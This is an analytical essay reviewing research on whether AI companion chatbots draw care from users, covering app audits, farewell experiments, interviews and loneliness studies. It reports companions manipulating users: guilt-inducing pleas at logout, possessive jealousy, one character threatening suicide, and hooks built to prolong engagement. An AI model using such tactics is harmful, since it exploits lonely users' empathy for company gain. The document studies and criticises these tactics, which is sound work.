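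Participants in the live version felt more empathy for Pleo when it showed emotion than when it did not, and their faces showed signs of negative emotion as they punished it. They also seemed to hesitate longer before punishing an expressive Pleo when a Nao with little authority gave the order, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. One was modeled on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told people to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner, who was really an actor. When the learner was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the matching experiment with a human. The participants who shocked the robot felt uncomfortable and sorry for it, but they continued. In another experiment, everyone destroyed a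 small robot with a hammer when told to, and most of them giggled or laughed as they did it. They may have laughed to release tension or because they found it funny.

People can feel concern for a robot and still obey an instruction to strike it. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a 2023 review, cites a study in which people with more empathic concern hesitated longer before striking a robot. In these experiments, participants usually followed the instruction despite their pity. Nobody tells someone at home to close a companion app, and the only request they get comes from the app itself.

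## How chatbots solicit care through words

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a study of young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, reports an exchange between a 24-year-old man and his ChatGPT companion. He told it that he was tired of studying and asked how it was doing. It replied that it was okay, but that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he got busy or his life improved. He immediately asked why it was worried about that.

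A chatbot's written plea can lead a user who came for comfort to offer it instead, sometimes within one message. The chatbot expresses a need, and the user reads a feeling into it, feels partly responsible for that feeling, and stays in the conversation to reassure the chatbot. Because nothing in the exchange looks or sounds like an infant, the words have to prompt the care that round cheeks or a cry would. Words can also be more precise than a cry. A cat's owner has to work out what the cat wants, but a chatbot can name its need, trace it to something the user has just said, and ask for whatever would relieve it.

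Users can care about a chatbot without believing that its feelings are real. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues interviewed 15 heavy users of Replika and 15 of ChatGPT for *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025). Many felt close to a chatbot while doubting that it had real human qualities. One man doubted that ChatGPT was alive but would hesitate to delete the app, because that would feel like killing it.

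### Two predictions of caregiving capture

De Freitas derives two predictions from caregiving capture, the use of simulated distress to keep users engaged. Both are still untested.

One is that a plea should work better on users who are more attached to the companion. Researchers could build up attachment in half of their participants, through personalisation, repeated conversations or an exchange of confidences. The chatbot would then plead with half of each group when they said goodbye. The results could be fitted to this equation:

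time stayed = b₀ + b₁·A + b₂·P + b₃·(A × P)

A is 1 for participants in the attached group and 0 for the others, and P is 1 for those who receive a plea and 0 for those who get a neutral goodbye. b₁ is the effect of attachment alone, and b₂ is the effect of a plea on someone with little attachment. Caregiving capture predicts that b₃, the additional effect of a plea on someone who is attached, is greater than zero. Finding that attached users stay longer would not be enough, because they may just enjoy the company, which b₁ already covers.

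The other prediction is about people who see less of others after they start using an AI companion. The usual explanations are that the AI satisfies their need for company, or that they prefer to avoid unpredictable people. De Freitas suggests that they are also giving the AI care that would have gone to people. If so, feeling responsible for the AI and guilty about leaving it should explain part of the link between using a companion and withdrawing from others, even after researchers control for how much comfort users seek from it. This is harder to test, because people who feel responsible for an AI may already have had fewer people to look after. Researchers would need to track both, starting before people use the app.

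### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas's main evidence for caregiving capture is an earlier study of what happens when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched for 60 common farewells and found at least one in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, and in some of the longest the rate passed 50%. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to tell an app that they are about to leave.

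The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model to play the user. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times for each app, starting afresh each time, and collected 1,200 replies. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and agreed on nearly all. They found six tactics they considered emotionally manipulative.

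| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that press for an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at a reward for staying | 16% |
| Restraint | Implies that the user can't leave without permission | 13% |
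| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent one | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and the researchers included it as a contrast. Their headline figure of 37% covers only the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. The rate for all six is 31%.

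Most of these replies do not clearly ask for care. Emotional neglect is the only tactic defined as expressing a need, and it appeared in 79 replies, or about 8% of those from the five apps. A complaint that the user is leaving too soon can also sound needy, but human hosts say the same thing out of politeness. The companions made their pleas after only four exchanges with a new user, and the audit doesn't show whether pleas become more common once a relationship has lasted for months.

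### What kept people in the conversation

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative message based on the audit. Participants could then either end the conversation by clicking a button or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

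| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was a hook, in which Jessie said that it wanted to tell the user one more thing. The paper's finding that manipulation can increase engagement by up to 14 times comes from this hook and refers to the increase in messages over the neutral goodbye. The total number of messages was nearly 16 times as high. In absolute terms, the hook added about three short messages and 80 seconds.

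Participants also rated how curious, angry and guilty they felt when they read the reply, and how much they thought they would enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is what one would expect if people sent a quick complaint and left. Expected enjoyment explained none of the increase.

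A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both. The experiment isn't a fair test of the prediction that attachment makes a plea more effective, because ten more minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot are unlikely to create much attachment, and the hook doesn't express a need.

### The plea and the missing guilt

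The reply that best fits caregiving capture is the one for emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It had the smallest effect of the five. People who received it stayed 26 seconds longer and sent 0.7 more messages on average than those who got the neutral goodbye. The difference was reliable, but people responded more to the promise of a remark than to a claim of total dependence.

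Guilt did not help explain the effect of the plea or of any other reply. The questions covered guilt, remorse and an urge to apologise for trying to leave, all of which caregiving capture should produce. Either the plea did not make people feel guilty enough, or guilt did not make them stay. Both possibilities count against caregiving capture as the explanation for these results. The analysis also suggests that the plea reduced people's curiosity about what Jessie would say next, which made them leave sooner.

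The theory could still be right about established users. People feel guilt mostly in close relationships, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that a single short conversation would produce much. They also did not ask about sympathy or concern, and a person can comfort someone without feeling guilty. But if a plea works only on users who are already attached, an experiment on strangers can't support caregiving capture either. De Freitas's 2026 paper presents the study as direct evidence that companion apps activate the caregiving system. It mentions that the tactics increased engagement but omits that guilt explained none of the increase.

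The conversations contain a few signs of care. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply, 50 for each type of reply. Among those who answered the plea, 54% were polite, 21% objected and 2% were curious. When the chatbot said it feared being left alone again, one participant told it that it had been "more than enough", and kept reassuring it after making clear that they were leaving. Another participant cheerfully told the chatbot that it was about to stop existing.

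The researchers had a category for politeness but none for reassurance, so they could not distinguish people who were worried about Jessie from people who were just being polite. Sorting the same conversations again with a separate category for reassurance would be an easy way to test whether the plea prompted care.

A third experiment measured the backlash. Its 1,137 participants read a short exchange in which a fictional company's companion gave one of the replies. They then answered questions about the company on 100-point scales.

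| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

The hook caused no measurable backlash, while the plea caused nearly as much as grabbing the user by the arm. The plea was therefore a poor choice for a company in these experiments, with the smallest gain in engagement and almost the largest loss of goodwill. Some participants in the first experiment complained about Jessie on Reddit, unprompted, calling it clingy, whiny or possessive. It reminded one of them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

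The three experiments had 3,458 participants in their final samples. None had a relationship with the chatbot, and those who reported the backlash had only read about a chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may react differently to the same words.

### Users who feel responsible

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, or were still doing so. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories in a diary exercise. One theme was "soliciting care." Participants said that their companions often expressed needs, and that this made them feel responsible for the companions' emotional well-being.

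A 20-year-old woman told her companion every morning that she loved it. It would repeatedly ask whether she meant it or was only there because it met some need of hers. She kept swearing that she did, but its replies still expressed doubt. She suspected that the platform used some of its messages to get her to chat. She also thought that the companion might need company more than she did, because it could feel alive only while they were talking. The Replika user who feared that an abandoned companion would curl up in a corner had much the same worry.

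Her account includes every step from expressed need to reassurance, and she remained concerned even though she saw through part of it. It also shows that, unlike a cat that stops crying once fed, a companion can keep expressing need indefinitely if it never accepts her reassurance.

A stronger plea did not always keep a user from leaving. When another woman wanted to break up with a possessive Character.AI character, it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened, the relationship ended, and she is now wary of trying another. A third woman's companion would block her during arguments, and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, so she often had to pay to make peace. Her relationship therefore generated revenue directly, though she may have been trying to recover a source of comfort more than to look after anyone.

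Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. They conclude that AI companions are designed to retain their users. Their interviews are good evidence of what the companions said and how users felt, but users can't know what the designers intended. The sample is also small, and the researchers found some participants through their online posts about their AI relationships.

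Users' feelings of obligation were already common enough to study when companions were much less fluent. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about Replika and mental health. One user felt guilty about not talking to their Replika enough, and imagined it sitting by the phone waiting for them. Another told their Replika they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. When one Replika said it felt empty and saw no point in living, its user did everything they could to make it feel loved.

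Laestadius and colleagues use the term role-taking for when a user adopts the chatbot's point of view and considers its supposed needs when deciding what to do. They argue that this distinguishes dependence on Replika from dependence on social media, whose users don't worry about how the app feels. The posts they studied are also the best evidence that pleas can produce the guilt that was missing from the farewell experiments. But the researchers had searched for posts that mentioned mental health, so the posts can't show how common the guilt is. They also can't show that guilt keeps people using the app, and the user who deleted a crying Replika is a counterexample.

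For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted on the same forum between 2017 and 2023, and classified most of them with GPT-4o. They counted 639 cases of controlling behaviour, which included obsessive clinginess, and 365 of manipulation, which included jealousy that made users feel guilty, together less than 3% of the excerpts. The rate in everyday use could be quite different, because people post the conversations that strike them. In one case of manipulation, a Replika asked for a necklace even though its user did not have enough virtual coins to buy it, and the user promised to try.

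Some users take on duties that no chatbot has asked for. A Replika user told Manoli and colleagues that she regularly backs up her chats with her companion. She described this as an ethical obligation to a partner who has no body and can't do it alone. She seems to have worked out for herself what the companion might need. Removing every plea from an app would not necessarily stop users from feeling responsible for their companions.

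### Raising and teaching a companion

People may also feel responsible for a companion because they believe they made it what it is. Twelve of the 30 people Manoli and colleagues interviewed thought their conversations helped the chatbot learn and develop. Some of the Replika users in Laestadius and colleagues' study believed the app mirrored whatever they brought to it, so those with mental health problems feared they had passed them on to the chatbot. One felt "extreme guilt" for raising a depressed Replika but couldn't delete it, because it was their best friend.

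Replika's description in Apple's app store, which Laestadius and colleagues quote, promised a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety" who would always be there to listen. The company was advertising an AI that looks after its user, but some users found themselves looking after the AI. A Tamagotchi, by contrast, is openly presented as something for its owner to raise.

Talk of "raising" a companion can have more to do with control than with protecting something vulnerable. One woman told Manoli and colleagues that men in online Replika communities mistreat their female companions and speak of training and raising them to their liking.

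### Where the pleas come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the manipulative replies arise and whether designers know how common they are. Pleas could come from scripts, training data, characters that users create, training that rewards engagement, or a combination of these.

A company could write a chatbot's pleas for care itself, just as Bandai's designers decided when a Tamagotchi would call. Replika's maker could have done this in 2022, when the app combined a language model with scripted dialogue. Laestadius and colleagues saw Instagram advertisements in which a Replika sent its user a selfie and said that it would dream about them. The company was evidently willing to present the app as having an inner life, but this doesn't show that it scripted any distress. Flourish's record shows that an app can avoid manipulative goodbyes, but it doesn't explain why the other apps produce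 them.

Pleas may also come from the training data. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, and Knox and colleagues suggest that they pick up jealousy from online forums and fiction. In 2023, the chatbot in the Bing search engine insisted to the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married, because he was not with it. Jealousy has little use in a search engine, so it is hard to see why anyone would have scripted it. The student's ChatGPT companion, which expressed worry that he would lose interest, also ran on a general-purpose product. But Knox and colleagues only presume that the relevant text is plentiful, and they don't trace any particular plea to it.

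The evidence is clearest for user-made characters, because their descriptions can state the neediness openly. Character.AI has hosted one called "possessive boyfriend". A user also created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. The audit's researchers chose at random from the popular characters that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI displayed, so the results for these apps partly reflect what users had written and which characters the apps promoted. Neither factor can explain the results for Replika, which offers a single companion and still gave manipulative replies to 31% of farewells.

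Training a chatbot for engagement would resemble how a cat learns which cries bring food. Suppose a company has a model try different replies and scores each one by how long the user stays afterwards. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, including pleas if they keep users in the conversation. But while a cat has no reason to cry for food once it has eaten, a model trained only to prolong conversations has no such stopping point, because the score doesn't depend on whether the user leaves happy or annoyed.

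Knox and colleagues note that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also cite OpenAI's explanation for withdrawing an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, in which the company acknowledged that optimising for engagement can make flattery worse. Such training could plausibly make a chatbot needier too, but flattery and neediness are different behaviours, and neither case shows that this has happened.

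The farewell study contains some evidence against this explanation. If apps had learned which replies keep people talking after a goodbye, hooks should have been the most common, because they were by far the most effective. But the audit found 58 hooks, compared with 79 replies that implied neglect and 128 that complained of an early exit, the two least effective tactics in the experiment. The pattern looks more like imitation of clingy people than the result of trial and error. Commercial pressure alone doesn't predict the replies either, since Chai carries advertising and sells premium features but had the lowest rate of these replies among the five commercial apps.

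However, a company might train its model to get users to return the next day rather than to delay their exit, and pleas might be better than hooks at bringing them back. Pleas might also work better on attached users than on the strangers in the experiment. The companies could answer much of this themselves by comparing a model's goodbyes before and after engagement training, and with and without its scripts and character descriptions.

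## Whether AI companions evoke more care than people or pets

Some users clearly feel responsible for a chatbot that says it needs them. De Freitas makes the stronger claim that AI companions draw more care than the people and animals who would otherwise receive it. The claim is based on a table comparing AI companions with four other kinds of things people become attached to.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | People | AI companions |
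|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the individual | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Seems to understand emotions | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Available on demand | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Seems to have an inner life | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Affirms the individual's feelings | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Unlikely to criticise or reject | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Prompts care | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

A tick means De Freitas considers the feature at least partly present. AI companions have all seven features, pets and people five each, and objects and celebrities one each. De Freitas concludes that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", which should draw unusually strong responses.

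But the table doesn't show how much each feature matters, or whether having more of them produces more care. A newborn can't affirm anyone's feelings and understands little of what adults feel, so it would score lower than a chatbot, yet hardly anything receives more care. Most of the features describe a companion that is good at comforting people. Some could even reduce care, since a companion that is always available and never upset with its user gives the user little to look after.

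### Closeness and mourning

The best comparative data come from Replika users. For the 2024 preprint *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues surveyed 101 of them through Reddit communities devoted to the app. Participants rated eight relationships, including those with a close friend, a close family member, a colleague, a favourite brand and their Replika. To show how close they felt, they chose from seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. They also rated how satisfied they were with each relationship and how much they could count on the other "when things go wrong".

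Replika scored higher than everything except the family member on all three measures. According to the preprint's abstract, users feel closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey question was about a close friend, who may not be their best friend.

These were committed users, 72% of whom paid a monthly subscription and 37% of whom saw their Replika as a partner. They also felt no closer to colleagues and acquaintances than to apps and brands, so the researchers suggested that they may be more reclusive than most people. In a similar survey that De Freitas describes, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. The high ratings for Replika may therefore depend on the product, the kind of person who joins a Replika forum, or both.

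None of the three questions measures how much care a person gives. Being able to count on someone when things go wrong is nearly the definition of receiving care, and a parent can feel very close to a baby who offers no such support.

For a second survey, Replika's chief executive helped the researchers recruit 120 users through the company's official Reddit and Discord channels. They imagined that their Replika, their pet and five other things had each ceased to exist, and rated on 100-point scales how much they would mourn each one and how disappointed they would be.

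| Loss | Expected mourning | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

Participants also expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, game character, voice assistant or car. In the research, which Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026, the order was the same, with Replika above every other technology but below a pet.

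This survey is the most direct evidence on whether AI companions evoke more care than people or pets, and it suggests that pets evoke more. Recruiting through the company's own channels should favour Replika, but the pet still came first by about 11 points. The gap would probably be wider among people less interested in AI companions. The survey did not ask about losing a person.

How often participants interacted with something also explained more of the variation in mourning (about 17%) than what type of thing it was (about 6%). The apparently special bond with Replika may come partly from users talking to it for many hours a week.

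Mourning is closer to care than satisfaction is, but it is not the same as care. One of the two mourning questions was whether life would have less meaning "for me", which is about the user's own loss. Asking users whether they would worry about what happened to the companion would have been more informative.

### Grief after real updates

The published study also examined real losses. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly colder GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

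An automated classifier sorted the posts by emotion. For the preprint, two of the researchers read 100 Replika posts that it had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 attributed it to losing the companion altogether, so the classifier overstated grief, though many posts did express it.

Users may also have been angry at the company. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a separate analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but the researcher concluded that users protested mainly because OpenAI had forced the switch on them.

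De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on these forums may differ from other users, for example by having fewer offline friends. He told Boles that he expects them to react more extremely than the average person, but suspects that the design of the apps contributes too. Neither explanation shows whether users are grieving the loss of a comforter or are concerned for the companion. Many Replika users complained of sexual rejection, which is clearly about something they no longer received.

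### Comfort from a chatbot and from a stranger

Experiments on loneliness compare AI companions directly with people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three co-authors randomly assigned American adults to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that posed as a person, and the results for that group include only the 37% who believed it was a person.

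| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they thought was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI, which ran on a version of GPT-3, relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. In a follow-up with GPT-4, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. But loneliness also fell over the week in a control group that only answered the questions, so it is unclear whether the relief from chatting built up from day to day.

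Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, assigned 296 first-year university students to text a chatbot called Sam, text a first-year student they didn't know, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Texting Sam improved students' mood compared with journaling, but was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness.

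The two sets of results are compatible, since a conversation can lift someone's mood for an hour without making them less lonely two weeks later. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have given the human partners an advantage over Sam. The students could also have gained a new friend on campus, which a chatbot can't offer.

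These experiments measure the comfort people received, so they can't show which partner people would do more for. But Li's team also found that students were more likely to return empathy to a human partner than to Sam, even though Sam expressed more of it. Li suggests that AI companions may not offer people the chance to give something back.

On this measure, people gave more support to a human stranger than to an AI, the opposite of what the strong claim predicts. But this isn't a fair test, because the researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend. A chatbot that listens, reassures and asks how the user is doing gives the user little reason to reassure it. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to make Sam needy.

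### Disagreement over attachment

De Freitas argues that AI companions meet all four standard criteria for an attachment bond: people want to stay close to the attachment figure, are distressed when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base from which to explore the world. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in Addictive Behaviors Reports that applied the same criteria to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review team, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct addiction.

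The review's original search records did not survive, so the team reconstructed the set of studies and does not present it as exhaustive. The review also covers work only up to 2025. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) covers a larger set of 51 publications and likewise found that researchers use labels such as attachment, reliance and dependence for different processes. Yan rated 16 of the 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and six as moderate. The search records for that review are also incomplete.

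The reviewers have the better argument about what the evidence shows. De Freitas supports each criterion with different studies of different people. The evidence for closeness comes from Replika users, including 14 who gave interviews, while much of the evidence for comfort comes from experiments on people who had just met the chatbot. Fifteen minutes with a human stranger relieved loneliness as well, but that doesn't show that those participants had become attached to the stranger. De Freitas also concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. A stronger study would test all four criteria in the same users, with the same companion.

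Neither position establishes whether AI companions evoke care. People help injured strangers and crying children they have never met, so a chatbot could trigger the caregiving system without attachment. But De Freitas expects pleas to work best on attached users, so if attachment to AI companions is usually weak, caregiving capture should be weak too.

### Other explanations for strong responses

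Suppose that an AI companion did receive unusual devotion from some users. There are at least five explanations that don't require a supernormal stimulus.

The most obvious explanation is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and feelings to things. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey that measured it with statements such as "I think AI is alive." People who worried about rejection reported more problematic use of AI, and the link was stronger among those who saw the AI as humanlike. De Freitas also cites a three-week trial with 183 people, in which those who most wanted social connection anthropomorphised their chatbot more. Anthropomorphism is compatible with the weak claim that AI companions evoke care, because a user has to see need in the machine before responding to it. But it doesn't support the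 strong claim that they evoke more care than people do. If people care for a chatbot only because it resembles a person, they should care for it no more than for a person in the same situation.

Politeness could explain many small kindnesses. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* cites research by Nass and Moon on how people apply social norms to computers. Politeness was also the most common response to the plea in the farewell experiments. But politeness is usually easy, so it should fade when helping takes effort and nobody will know who helped.

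Some users treat their companion as a character in a story they are writing. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes escapist role-play from using a chatbot as a pseudosocial companion. One role-play user, quoted in PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, described the chats as a way "to create stories and day dream". Writing fan fiction or drawing worked well as a substitute for such users. These activities would probably not satisfy someone who believed that a particular companion was waiting for them, so researchers could use them to tell the two kinds of user apart. Fiction can't fully explain users' care for their companions, since the Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite game character.

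Loneliness may lower the threshold for responding, as captivity apparently did for Tinbergen's robin. Many companion users are lonely. De Freitas cites a survey in which 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Cleverbot conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted an average of 34 minutes, versus 18 for the others. But loneliness doesn't affect everyone in the same way. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 active users to examine how the intimacy people seek from AI companions varies with age and attachment style.

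One of the Cleverbot exchanges shows how hard it can be to separate loneliness from care. The chatbot told a user that it needed them, and the user replied, "No one's ever needed me." Cleverbot built its replies from messages that earlier users had typed, so the plea was probably first written by a person. The user may have wanted to look after the chatbot, or may have been comforted by feeling needed. Someone who is comforted by being needed has a reason to give care even when the recipient needs fairly little.

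The simplest explanation is that chatbots are always available. Friends are often busy or asleep, so people can give a chatbot more hours of attention even if each hour with a friend is better. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports a year-long survey of 2,149 people by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who suggest that these easy but shallow conversations may displace more rewarding ones.

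AI can displace human contact even when hardly anyone treats it as a companion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Most of them (84%) used AI most often for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Convenience explains these results better than De Freitas's suggestion that users withdraw from others because their care goes to the AI, since these participants mostly used it for work.

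### An experiment that would measure care directly

None of these studies gave people the chance to make the same sacrifice to help an AI companion, a person and an animal. The obedience experiments with electric shocks came closest. Participants were more willing to hurt a robot than a human being, but they were following orders. A better experiment would let people choose whether to help.

Each participant could spend equal time over two weeks getting to know three recipients, knowing which was which: an AI companion, a stranger and a shelter dog. At the end, each recipient would show no need, a mild need or a strong need for company, chosen at random. Independent raters would first check that a strong need looked equally urgent in all three. Only the AI would have a fourth, exaggerated level, such as a claim that it exists only for the participant. This level corresponds to the red rod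 in the gull experiments.

The dog can't ask for help in words, which complicates the comparison. Researchers could run two versions of the study. In the first, a staff member describes each recipient's need in the same neutral sentences. In the second, the AI and the stranger write their own messages, and the dog whines on video. If the AI received more help only in the second version, the way it asks would explain the difference.

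The favour should be dull, private and separate from the conversation. After logging off, participants could copy out rows of digits for up to 30 minutes without pay. Each minute of work would give the recipient a minute of company from someone else. Participants would get no further conversation themselves, so they would have no reason to work out of curiosity or enjoyment. Nobody would see who had helped, which should make people less likely to help out of politeness. Money would be a poorer measure, because people who felt sorry for a chatbot might still refuse to pay the company that makes it.

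Researchers should compare both the total help and the amount that need adds:

extra care = minutes worked at a given level of need − minutes worked when there is no need

Suppose people worked 6 minutes for an AI that needed nothing and 8 for one that pleaded, and 3 and 7 minutes for the dog in the same two conditions. The AI would receive more help, but its plea would add only 2 minutes, compared with 4 for the dog, so its lead would come from general liking. To meet the three tests for a supernormal stimulus, the AI's exaggerated plea would have to bring it more help than the dog or the stranger received at their neediest, and the exaggeration would have to cause the increase.

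About 130 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two of the recipients, if everyone helped all three. The researchers should measure loneliness and the tendency to anthropomorphise beforehand, to see whether either accounts for the result.

Two weeks may still be too short for a bond to form. A second group of established companion users, who also have a pet and a close friend, could work for their own companion, pet or friend. Recruiting them from a general survey rather than a Replika forum would avoid selecting the most devoted users. The researchers would also have to record how long each relationship had lasted and how many hours a week it took up, since frequent contact alone could make people work harder.

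## Harms and benefits of caring for an AI companion

The care an AI companion prompts can do harm or good, even if a dog or a child would prompt more. A user who feels responsible for a chatbot may lose sleep or money over it, while a care-home resident may be happier with a robot seal to stroke. Anyone who objects to the chatbot has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the seal.

### When prompting care is manipulation

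Crying babies, hungry cats and charity appeals all prompt care. Whether such a signal is manipulative depends on whether the need is real, whether the person responding would endorse the influence if someone explained it, and who benefits. Few people would call a hungry baby manipulative when it cries. It needs milk, its parents want to know that, and it benefits by being fed.

The most important consideration is whether people would endorse an appeal to their care if they knew how it worked. Readers weep over fictional characters and would happily buy the next novel even if they knew how the author had moved them. A digital pet that acted sleepy at midnight to get its owner to bed would also be faking a need, but many owners would welcome the trick. A real need doesn't justify every appeal, since a charity could use a real famine to frighten someone into giving more than they can afford.

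People's wishes can conflict, so the wishes that count are the ones they would hold on reflection. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. A companion user may likewise choose a possessive character, enjoy its jealousy, and still wish they spent fewer evenings reassuring it.

| | Is the need real? | Would the user endorse the influence? | Who gains? |
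|---|---|---|---|
| Toy that asks to be fed | No | Usually, as a game, though a parent must judge for a small child | The child, and the maker when it sells the toy |
| Therapy robot | No | Some users can't judge, so relatives decide | The user, and often the staff |
| Chatbot that pleads at logout | No good evidence that it is | Probably not | Mainly the company |

How Bandai makes money from the Tamagotchi can change how we judge the toy. Once the company charges for babysitting, it profits from the owner's worry about leaving the toy alone, and the same beep comes closer to manipulation.

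The therapy robot is the hardest case, because a person with dementia may take it for a live animal and forget any explanation. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), researchers got written consent from relatives when participants could not give it, and asked participants to agree aloud at every session. Agreeing to hold a robot is weaker than endorsing its influence, but being asked lets the person refuse. The review *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* mentions another worry, that social robots infantilise patients or dehumanise their care.

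The pleading chatbot does badly on all three questions. People who read its plea in the farewell experiments resented the company for it, so they are unlikely to have endorsed the plea. A user who had asked for a clingy character might endorse it, at least until they wanted to leave.

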